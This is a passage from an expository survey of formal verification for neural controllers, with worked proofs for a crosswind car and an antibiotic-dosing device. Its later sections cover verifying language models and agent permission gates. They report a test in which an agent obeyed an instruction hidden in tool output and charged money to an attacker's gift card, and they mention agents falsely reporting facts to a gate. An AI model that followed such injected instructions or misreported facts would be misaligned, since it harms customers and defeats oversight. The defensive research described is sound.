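Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the dependence on order. It stores each value as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256, and adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided that the total fits in the available bits. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) explains that the designer has to balance range, precision and the risk of overflow. With a fixed number of bits, smaller steps increase precision but lower the largest value that can be stored.

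When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their small classifier to 8-bit integers, its outputs became identical on all four of their Raspberry Pi boards and with both sets of routines. Two larger image classifiers, one with 25.6 million parameters, also gave identical outputs on two boards whose processors use different instructions. Outputs would differ on some desktop and server processors because one of their instructions caps certain intermediate totals at 32,767. A total of 40,000 would become 32,767 on those processors but not on other chips.

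The integer network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the original doesn't transfer automatically. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) computed bounds on the difference between the two for ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and found that the bounds grew too large with depth to be of practical use. Verifying the integer network directly looks more promising. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for linear specifications, this problem is in NP, as it is for real numbers. But the leading verifiers work with real numbers, so engineers would need different tools.

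A second option is to keep floating point and fix the order of every sum, so that a verifier can follow it. Many machine-learning libraries have a "deterministic mode", but *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that this guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software. To get identical results on different hardware, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the way a sum is split depend only on its length, and reports identical outputs for a network's linear layers on three types of GPU.

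Fixing the order usually slows the computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes GPU routines from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a language model. Their first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The slowdown seems to be shrinking. Yang and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end, with matrix multiplication about as fast as usual in most cases.

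A deterministic network isn't necessarily safe, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. Determinism helps a verifier only if the verifier knows the order of the arithmetic operations, which the makers of GPU libraries don't fully disclose. Yang and colleagues worked out by experiment the order that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses, then wrote routines that match its results bit for bit. They also built a sound checker that decides whether two compiled GPU programs always produce the same bits. Such a checker might one day let engineers verify a simple program and run a faster one in its place.

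Engineers could also skip the theoretical network and verify the program's source code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems with known answers about neural network code in C. On average the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest unsolved. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes chips that compute with real numbers directly, so that the hardware behaves like the mathematics, but the project is still exploratory.

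The gap looks manageable for a small controller on known hardware. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough that their designers could probably run them in 64-bit arithmetic, where Murray lost no certificates to rounding, or convert them to integers and verify the integer version. Neither option is realistic for a large model that runs in 16 bits on whichever GPUs are free.

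## From the network to the physical system it steers

A controller can behave exactly as proved and still steer a car off the road, because the car's path also depends on the wind, the sensors and the car itself. A proof of safety therefore needs a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings, called a world model, as with ACAS Xu.

### A proof in two parts

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the neural network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is the world model. The safety property of the whole system is Φ, so the goal is to prove Φ(W(S(N))). Neural network verifiers can't handle general physics, and proof assistants can't handle large networks. The method therefore uses an intermediate property ψ, which concerns the network alone, and two proofs:

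ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural network verifier proves the first statement. The second covers every function f with the right inputs and outputs, so a person or an AI can prove it in a proof assistant without looking at the network's weights. It therefore holds for N, and together the two statements give Φ(W(S(N))). If engineers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the first proof.

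The hard part is choosing a ψ that is strong enough to make the second statement true but weak enough for the network to satisfy.

### A car in a crosswind

Their main example adapts a problem from Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Its position is its distance from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other, and its velocity is its sideways velocity. At each step:

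new wind speed = old wind speed + wind shift
new position = old position + old velocity + new wind speed
new reading = new position + sensor error
new velocity = old velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

The wind shift is at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor error is at most 0.25. The wind speed itself has no limit. Φ requires the position to stay between −3 and 3 after any number of steps. ψ requires that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

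|controller(new reading, old reading) + 2 × (new reading) − (old reading)| < 1.25

The network's output must differ by less than 1.25 from the ideal correction, which is −2 × (new reading) + (old reading). If the car moved from 1 to 2 in the last step and nothing changed, it would move on to 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. The ideal correction is therefore −3, which would bring the car back to the centre at 0. The difference between the network's output and the ideal correction is its deviation.

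To see where the car goes next, start from the update rules:

next position = new position + new velocity + next wind speed

The new velocity is the old velocity plus the controller's output, and the next wind speed is the new wind speed plus another wind shift. The old velocity and the new wind speed together moved the car from its old position to its new one, so

next position = 2 × (new position) − (old position) + wind shift + output

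Now replace the output by −2 × (new reading) + (old reading) + deviation. Each reading is a position plus an error, so the positions cancel:

next position = wind shift − 2 × (new error) + (old error) + deviation

The size of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road.

This argument uses ψ, which applies only while both readings are within 3.25 of zero. The readings are in that range because the car was on the road when the sensor took them. Each step is safe only because the earlier ones were, so the proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. One that works has three parts:

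- The position is between −3 and 3.
- The latest reading is within 0.25 of the position.
- Position + velocity + wind speed is between −2 and 2.

The sum in the third part is where the car would be after the next step if the wind didn't shift, so a shift of at most 1 keeps the car within 3. By the calculation above, the sum after that step is −2 × (new error) + (old error) + deviation. This is smaller in size than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, so the third part holds again. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), the first paper on the method, starts every quantity at zero, which satisfies all three parts. The modelled car therefore never leaves the road. This holds even if the wind speed grows without limit, because the car's velocity grows to oppose it.

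The 1990 controller, which was ordinary code, has nearly the same invariant. It works in whole numbers and detects only which side of the course the vehicle is on. A tutorial from Imandra re-proves its safety by listing 13 "good" combinations of the position with the sum of wind speed and velocity. In all 13, the position and that sum add up to between −2 and 2.

The car theorem is weaker than it sounds because the modelled car has no width. If the units are metres, a car 2 metres wide whose centre is 2.9 metres from the middle of the road satisfies Φ with nearly half of it over the edge. The problem also doesn't need a neural network. A line of code that returns −2 × (new reading) + (old reading) satisfies ψ with no deviation. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues concede that their network, with over 20,000 nodes, was "complete overkill". In a later paper, also called *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke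 and colleagues (2024) describe the example as a toy and suggest that a network in a real car would also pursue other goals, such as reaching waypoints. In this example, ψ would leave it a margin of 1.25 on either side to do so.

### A worse sensor

Suppose the sensor error can reach 0.5 instead of 0.25. The bound on the next position becomes 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, so the proof fails. A car whose network satisfies ψ could in fact leave the road on its second step:

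1. The wind shifts by 1 and moves the car from 0 to 1. The sensor reads 0.5.
2. The ideal correction is −1. The network returns 0.2, a deviation of 1.2, which ψ permits. The velocity is now 0.2.
3. The wind shifts by 1 again, to a speed of 2. The car moves to 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2.

Every statement that the verifier and the proof assistant checked is still true. The theorem simply doesn't apply to this car.

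The calculation also shows how to repair the proof. If the error is at most E and the deviation is less than D, the car stays on the road as long as 1 + 3E + D is at most 3. With E = 0.5, the network must keep its deviation below 0.5 for readings up to 3.5 from zero. Engineers could train and verify a network for that stricter ψ. If E is above 2/3, no D is small enough for this argument to work.

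### Joining the two proofs

Until recently, researchers who split a proof in this way combined the two halves by hand. Vehicle, a program by Daggitt and colleagues, automates this step. The user writes ψ once, in terms of quantities such as distances. Vehicle converts it into a training objective for the network, questions for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant.

The conversion matters because the network doesn't receive distances. The software around it first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. One of the two questions that Marabou must answer is whether the network has an output y₀ for inputs x₀ and x₁, each between 0.09375 and 0.90625, such that

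16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

Few people would recognise this as half of ψ, and someone who derived it by hand could easily get a number wrong.

The proof assistant does not check Marabou's answer. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ(N) is an axiom, so the final theorem depends on Vehicle and Marabou as well as the kernel. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace the axiom with a certificate that the proof assistant can check. Vehicle also stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network file it verified, so the proof fails if someone changes the file. This check works in Rocq and Agda but not yet in Isabelle or Imandra, where a retrained network could replace the verified one without warning. Vehicle treats the network as a function on real numbers, so rounding is a separate risk.

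### A device that doses an antibiotic

The second example from Daggitt and colleagues involves a continuous process, the rise and fall of a drug in the blood, whereas the car moves in discrete steps. A device gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

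The world model treats the body as a single container of blood with volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate kₐ and leaves it at a rate kₑ, so at time t after a dose D its concentration is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises to a peak and then decays. The total concentration is the sum over all doses, and Φ requires the total never to exceed a safe limit. The network's property ψ is

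current concentration + peak of the new dose alone ≤ safe limit

To get from ψ to Φ, the proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are therefore falling by the time the device gives a new one. From then on, they add up to at most the concentration at that moment, and the new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit. By induction, the same holds for every later dose.

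In the version that Vehicle exports to Rocq, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the limit is 30. Each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration, so a patient whose concentration is 20 can receive up to about 240 units. Marabou confirmed that the network satisfies its specification. The rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

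The exported specification differs slightly from the formula for ψ, to suit Marabou. When the concentration is above 99% of the limit, it only requires the dose to be below 0.001. At exactly the limit, such a dose would push the total over by about 0.00004, which is medically insignificant but violates Φ.

The assumptions about the patient matter much more. The specification covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100. On the usual scale, many healthy adults have a white cell count below 7.5, so a patient who recovers could move outside the theorem's range. The proof also treats kₑ as fixed, but vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, which illness can damage. If kₑ fell to half its assumed value, the largest dose ψ permits for a patient with no drug in the blood would produce a peak concentration of almost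 40 instead of 30.

Φ rules out only overdoses. A network that always gave almost nothing would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

### Reachability analysis

Other tools analyse the network and its surroundings together, without anyone having to invent ψ or an invariant. In the talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) calls this the dominant automated approach. The tools use reachability analysis, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains for systems that move in steps. The tool starts from the set of possible initial states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in one step. It repeats this from each new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

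Computing the sets exactly is usually impractical, so the tools compute sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess can build up from step to step. In the car example, a crude tool might record only the range of each quantity. After one step, the wind speed and the position are each between −1 and 1, and the reading is between −1.25 and 1.25. The controller's output, and so the velocity, can be anything from −3.75 to 3.75. In the second step, the wind speed is between −2 and 2. The tool adds the ranges of position, velocity and wind speed, and concludes that the new position is between −6.75 and 6.75. The true limit is below 3, but the tool misses this because separate ranges don't show that the velocity opposes the drift.

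Real tools keep track of some of these relationships and do much better. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) gives the latest results of an annual competition in which several of them take part. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the tools still rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, and their performance worsens quickly as the system gets more complex. At ten steps a second, 300 steps cover half a minute. That might be enough for an aircraft encounter that short, but not for a car that has to stay on the road for a whole journey.

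A tool can extend its guarantee to unlimited time if the set of possible states at a later step fits inside the set for an earlier one. This never happens with the car, because the highest possible wind speed increases by 1 at every step. The invariant avoids the problem by bounding a sum that includes both wind speed and velocity, rather than either one separately.

### What the proof takes for granted

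Both methods prove something about W, but neither can show that W describes a real road. In their abstract, Boyer, Green and Moore are careful to state their theorem about "the simulated vehicle".

The car theorem assumes that the sensor is accurate to within 0.25, that the wind never shifts by more than 1 in a step, and that the car moves as the update rules describe. The last assumption is the least realistic, because the model lets the car reach any sideways velocity instantly. If a real car could reach a sideways velocity of at most 5, a steady wind of 6 would push it off the road whatever the controller did.

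Engineers can collect evidence for such assumptions by measuring gusts, testing sensors and driving cars on a track. But a gust can be stronger than any on record, and a sensor that was accurate when new may be inaccurate when covered in ice.

A proof assistant can help identify which assumptions a safety argument needs. Linker (2017), in *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, proved in Isabelle that cars on a motorway never collide, using a restrictive definition of their sensors. He then relaxed the definition to cover more ordinary sensors. Linker's *Theory Safety_Regular* contains a machine-checked proof that the safety theorem fails for these sensors, followed by a corrected theorem for controllers that take account of what other cars can sense. This shows how much can depend on one definition, but whether a particular sensor fits either model still has to be measured.

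### Why a camera is harder

An engineer can check a distance sensor against a tape measure. The error is a single number with a few physical causes, which the engineer can test one at a time.

Now suppose the car estimates its position from a camera image, using a second network g. The car theorem would need this:

for every position p and every image x that the camera could take at p, |g(x) − p| ≤ 0.25

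The image depends on the position p, but also on shadows, rain, worn paint, dirt on the lens and other objects on the road. Defining which images the camera could take at p is as hard as defining a stop sign in pixels. Local robustness would not cover a shadow across the lane markings. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is not currently easy to apply to computer vision, because there is no clear criterion of correctness.

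They point to work that gives statistical guarantees for such networks instead. Suppose tests show that g's error exceeds 0.25 for only one image in 10,000. At ten images a second, that is still one such error about every 17 minutes. Most of these would do no harm, because the car leaves the road only if the wind and the network's deviation also push it the same way. However, camera errors tend to cluster, since the fog that spoils one image will spoil the next hundred. The test images may also have come from cars that human drivers kept near the centre of the lane, which would make them poor evidence of g's accuracy near the edge, where it matters most.

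### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer made a general argument of this kind in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He agreed with De Millo and colleagues that formal verification could not deliver what its supporters seemed to promise, but he rejected their reason, which was that nobody reads long proofs. Fetzer argued that a proof establishes relations between abstract things, such as algorithms, whereas a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. People can know how a physical process will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. One can prove what an abstract machine will do because its axioms define it, but when the same axioms describe a real computer, they are empirical claims that might be false.

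The article made many computer scientists angry. Ten of them wrote to the journal that had published it to protest that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody in the field made, because people who verify programs know that they are reasoning about models. In saying so, they conceded his main point. Their reply is also less reassuring when a company advertises a product as "proved safe" to customers who don't know that the proof is about a model.

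The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in 1989. He agreed that it is a fallacy to equate a mathematical model with the thing it models, but observed that the gap between the two exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold is also reasoning about idealised steel. The calculation is still useful because people have tested steel long enough to know roughly how far it departs from the ideal.

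Fetzer seems right that no proof can guarantee the behaviour of a physical system, but this does not seem to show that proofs about physical systems have little value. Nobody could test a car against infinitely many sequences of gusts and sensor errors. The car proof reduces that problem to a few questions about gusts, sensors and steering that people can test. How much this helps depends on how good the answers are. They can be good for a distance sensor on a known vehicle, but they are much weaker for a camera, and weaker still where the world model would have to include people who react to what the system does.

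### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A system can also test its assumptions as it operates. The car cannot measure the wind or its own sensor error directly, but it can compare three successive readings with the last correction it made:

M = (latest reading) − 2 × (previous reading) + (reading before that) − (last correction)

By the update rules, M equals the latest wind shift plus the latest sensor error, minus twice the previous error, plus the error before that. If the assumptions hold, the absolute value of M is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2. A larger value proves that an assumption has failed, although not which one, and the car can then slow down or hand over to a driver.

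A small value of M proves much less. If the sensor always reads exactly 1 unit too low, its errors cancel in M and the alarm never sounds, even though the car keeps to one side and can drift as far as 3.25 from the centre.

The alarm can also come too late. In the earlier example with a sensor error of 0.5, the car reached 3.2 on its second step. Only the reading taken there could have revealed the fault, and if that reading was accurate, M was exactly 2 and there was no alarm. The dosing device has a similar problem. If the patient's kidneys clear the drug at half the expected rate, the concentration before the second dose would be about 3.6 instead of 0.3. The device would detect the difference only after the first dose had peaked at almost 40.

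For this reason, a monitor works best when the system has time to wait and a safe way to stop. A dosing device could begin with a small test dose, and it can stop dosing and call a nurse. A car in fast traffic has no equally safe fallback, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The fallback also needs its own safety argument, with assumptions about brakes, drivers or nurses.

With a camera, the monitor would have to recognise images for which the position estimate is unreliable. Engineers can catch some of these with a second sensor, for example by comparing the estimate with satellite positioning. They would probably train another network to recognise the rest, and would then need evidence that this network detects the fog.

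## Language models, agents and the software around them

Nobody can yet write a world model that includes the people who read a large language model's answers. Engineers can still try to prove properties of the language model alone, of the ordinary software it runs in, or of the layer that carries out the actions it requests. Proofs about the software and the action layer are much further along, largely because they don't depend on the model's weights.

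### The model as a fixed function

A trained language model is a fixed function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. One can state exact properties of this process, such as that the model never outputs a particular password s:

for every prompt x of at most N tokens, the answer to x does not contain s

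Most language models, as people normally run them, have some chance, however tiny, of producing any given string, so no proof can show that they never produce a particular one. The last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities using exponentials, which are never zero, and the program then picks tokens at random according to those probabilities. A model can be guaranteed never to produce a string only if the program restricts the choice, for instance by always picking the most probable token. Even then, a proof has to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and the network is far larger than any that verifiers can handle.

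A few lines of code that delete the password s from every answer would give the same guarantee. But neither the code nor the proof would stop the model from spelling the password backwards. The password's owner wants nobody to learn it, which depends on what readers can work out from the answers. "Never gives dangerous help" is even harder to write as a formula, for the same reasons that make harmlessness hard to specify.

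### Proofs about small transformers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves a lower limit on the accuracy of a whole, though tiny, transformer. The model had a single attention-only layer, and its task was to name the largest of K numbers.

The obvious way to prove how accurate a model is is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. If each input is a list of K numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, this takes about 17 million runs when K is 4, which is easy, but about 10³⁶ runs when K is 20.

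A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a network's weights implement. A natural algorithm for this task is to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. If the weights did exactly that, the work would hardly grow with K, because a proof would only have to confirm that each number attracts far more attention than any smaller one and that the model copies each number correctly.

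Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that such understanding shortens proofs. They call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". An interpretation is never exactly right, and what it leaves unexplained looks like noise. Suppose it leaves ten small errors, each of which can raise or lower the score of the right answer by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 3. A proof has to allow for all ten lowering the score, so if the right answer leads by 5, the proof fails even though the model is nearly always right. Larger models have many more such errors. One option they suggest is to settle for guarantees about the typical case, but these would not cover the worst case.

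*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, and presents the method mainly as a way to grade interpretations. A more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound for less computation. This is useful to people who study networks, but grading interpretations is a different goal from certifying a large model. The method also needs a task with known right answers, and a request for medical advice has no answer as clearly defined as "the largest number".

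### Statistical certification

Since a proof covering all prompts is infeasible, some researchers certify a probability instead. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a specification requiring a model to respond safely with probability at least 0.99 to prompts from a chosen distribution of attempts to elicit harm. To test it, one draws prompts independently from the distribution and counts the safe responses.

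Suppose a model responds safely to all of 299 such prompts. If its failure rate were above 1%, the chance of this result would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So the failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Lumos* uses, gives similar limits when some responses are unsafe.

Unlike a proof, this certificate could be wrong because the sample was lucky, so it comes with a confidence level. It also allows failures. With a failure limit of 1%, a model that answers a million such prompts a day could fail on 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a single failure.

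The distribution matters most, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts from it. Random sampling would almost never hit x = 1/2, the one input at which the earlier two-neuron network outputs zero, but an attacker who knows this input can use it every time. Testers can include known attacks in the distribution, but not ones nobody has invented yet.

For a single prompt, a program can bound the chance of an unacceptable answer without sampling, because the model assigns an exact probability to every answer. Suppose the program finds acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.03. It hasn't explored the remaining 0.07, so the chance of an unacceptable answer must be between 0.03 and 0.10. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes deterministic bounds for each prompt and uses sampling only to choose the prompts. For each of five models,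 it established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a distribution of privacy tests were risky. It counted prompts it couldn't settle as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

That result is evidence of danger, which is easier to establish than safety. But plain sampling often fails to establish even danger for well-trained models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful outputs are so rare that a sample usually contains none, so the lower limit on the probability of harm is zero. Its method steers the model towards harmful outputs. This can still give a rigorous lower limit, because one can calculate how probable each output would have been without the steering. If the search finds a harmful answer that the unsteered model gives with probability one in a million, the total probability of harm is at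 least one in a million.

All of these methods need a way to decide which answers count as harmful. Testers with thousands of answers to assess often use another language model as the judge, and the judge makes mistakes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often a judge is wrong. The bound remains valid even if a tester tries many judges on one sample and keeps the best, which may just have been lucky. But it assumes that the weights of the model being judged, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its way of picking tokens and the distribution of prompts all stay the same, so it has to be computed again if an update changes any of these.

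### Proofs about the surrounding software

Much of the code around a language model is ordinary software whose behaviour people can specify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. People had already written small test programs, called entry points, that pass those inputs to each library's functions.

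The proofs cover 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, too many for a fuzzer to ever try them all.

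The theorems are about a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and an operating system that behaves like Linux. It runs one thread at a time, and each program is a single file that contains all the library code it needs. Because the proofs start from the compiled machine instructions, a compiler bug cannot invalidate them, as it could a proof about source code.

Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs are about 180 million lines long, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

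Trying to prove the absence of crashes also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches, so some of the theorems apply only to the patched code and don't protect people who still run the old version. Some entry points remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications too.

### Specifications taken from tests

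Anthropic and Theorem derived the specifications for 239 safety properties from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test checks whether one input crashes the program, and the corresponding specification states that no input up to the size limit does. This avoids much of the trouble with formal statements, because people looking for bugs had chosen what to test before any AI tried to prove it, and years of fuzzing had shown that the tests were useful.

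The theorems also have the same limits as the tests. If no entry point calls a function, the proofs don't cover it. A decompression library that returned a blank file for every input would pass, unless an assertion compared the result with the original. To prove stronger properties, somebody has to supply a stronger specification. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard for compressed data.

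Nobody could convert tests of a language model's harmlessness in the same way. A model of the machine defines what counts as a crash, but a person or another language model has to judge whether each piece of advice is dangerous.

The project also used testing to support a specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. The proof can't show that this description is accurate. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. The rest, about 850 programs if the figure is exact, were known special cases.

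### From the modelled computer to a real one

The proofs don't cover faults that involve multiple threads, libraries loaded at runtime, or malfunctioning hardware. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that the proofs also use musl, a small standard C library, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger one.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder verification is in the more usual setting of an x86 processor and the glibc library. On RISC-V, musl's function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The glibc version that ran on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The companies Zellic and V12 nevertheless produced a Lean proof that covers an x86 program linked with glibc from start to exit. The proof assumes that the program runs on one specific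 processor, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

Google DeepMind verified more ambitious properties of code for ARM processors in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). It proved security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging protocol Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Forward secrecy cannot be expressed as a fuzz test, so people guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust, which is a tiny fraction of the whole but far more than most users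 will read.

Engineers have also used these methods on the software that runs AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through other programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Claude also wrote the formal model, so a mistake in translating the code could hide a bug.

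Proofs like these can prevent one kind of attack on an agent. If an agent opens a malicious XML file, a verified library prevents the file from corrupting the computer's memory. But the library still passes the file's text to the language model exactly as written, including any hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger.

### Permissions that hold for every model output

An agent can't send an email by itself. It outputs a request, called a tool call, and ordinary code carries it out. Suppose all outgoing messages pass through a small program, the gate, with a list L of permitted addresses:

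gate(a, m): if a is on L, send message m to address a; otherwise do nothing

The safety property is

for every a and m, if gate(a, m) sends a message, it sends it to an address on L

The proof has two cases. If a is on L, the message goes to a, which is on the list. If it isn't, nothing goes out. The language model doesn't appear in the proof, so the theorem holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker has taken control of it or a developer has replaced it with another model. The gate's proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, whereas the car in the crosswind needed a network that satisfied ψ, which took a neural network verifier to prove.

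It does require that the rest of the system give the agent no other way to send information out. If the agent can load web pages, for example, it can put a secret in the address of a page on somebody else's server. The agent must also be unable to edit L. These are properties of ordinary software too, so engineers can try to prove them.

The theorem doesn't cover what the message contains. An agent could send the accounts department a false invoice or tell a nurse the wrong dose while emailing only addresses in L. A permitted recipient could also forward a confidential message to anyone. A company could prevent all of this by removing every address from L, but the agent then couldn't send any email.

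More detailed rules can catch some of these cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each action. The monitor can then block a message influenced by confidential data, even if it is going to a permitted outside address. But a language model can mix anything it has read into anything it writes, so a cautious monitor has to treat every message sent after the agent opens a confidential file as influenced by that file, and will block many harmless ones.

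### What the gates achieved in tests

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports on a gate, verified in Lean, for agents that use small language models. The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow a company's policy while dealing with customers. Without the gate, one agent followed an instruction hidden in a tool's output and charged a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. Agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and agents with it made none. When the agents received feedback from the gate, their success at the tasks didn't change significantly.

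The zero follows from how the gate works, so the other two results are more informative. They show that agents break such rules in practice and that enforcing the rules need not make the agents much less useful. But the count of forbidden calls includes only those that break the formal policy, so it misses calls that break a rule the company intended but left out of the policy.

In *NOMOS* (2026), for example, an agent may send money only to known recipients and may not change a basic-economy booking. Both rules refer to database entries, so they are easy to state formally. The *NOMOS* gate takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims, so an agent cannot get a transfer approved just by falsely reporting that a recipient is known.

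The researchers compared the formal gate with an earlier design, PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the dialogue and checks each action that would change something. Their version of PolicyGuard made 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations, which took 74% longer on average. The formal gate decides in microseconds without calling a model. However, it enforces a faulty rule as written, while a model that reads the dialogue could in principle notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case.

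### Where the formal policy comes from

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and translating them into formal rules by hand is slow, so several groups use language models to do it. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have one model draft rules in the policy language Cedar while another criticises them. On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than hand-coded rules from earlier work. A rule can still mistranslate the sentence it covers, for the same reasons as in autoformalised mathematics.

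*ActGov* (2026) uses Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, to compare draft rules with properties that people have fixed in advance. Suppose the draft allows every payment below €50, but a fixed property forbids payments to unknown recipients without the user's confirmation. The solver searches for a case that the draft allows and the property forbids, and finds an unconfirmed payment of €20 to an unknown recipient. The language model revises the draft, and the new rules go into use only when the solver proves that no such case remains.

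*VeriGuard* (2025) derives both the policy code and its formal constraints from a request in ordinary language, then proves that the code meets the constraints. If the code and constraints reflect the same misinterpretation of the request, the proof will still succeed. *VeriGuard* uses several rounds of refinement to make this less likely.

Mistakes that make a policy too strict are easier to find than mistakes that make it too loose. If a gate blocks legitimate refunds, customers will complain the same day, and *ActGov* uses records of harmless tasks to find overly strict rules before deployment. If a gate allows a refund it should block, the system appears to work until someone exploits the mistake.

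Some rules also depend on what a person meant. For example, companies often require explicit confirmation before an agent deletes anything. If a user writes "fine, but keep the photos", the system has to decide which deletions the user has confirmed. *ActGov* uses a language model to turn such context into one of a fixed set of values, and the solver's guarantee applies to those values. If the model records a confirmation the user never gave, the gate will correctly apply its rules to false information. A confirmation button shown with a list of the files avoids this problem but interrupts the user.

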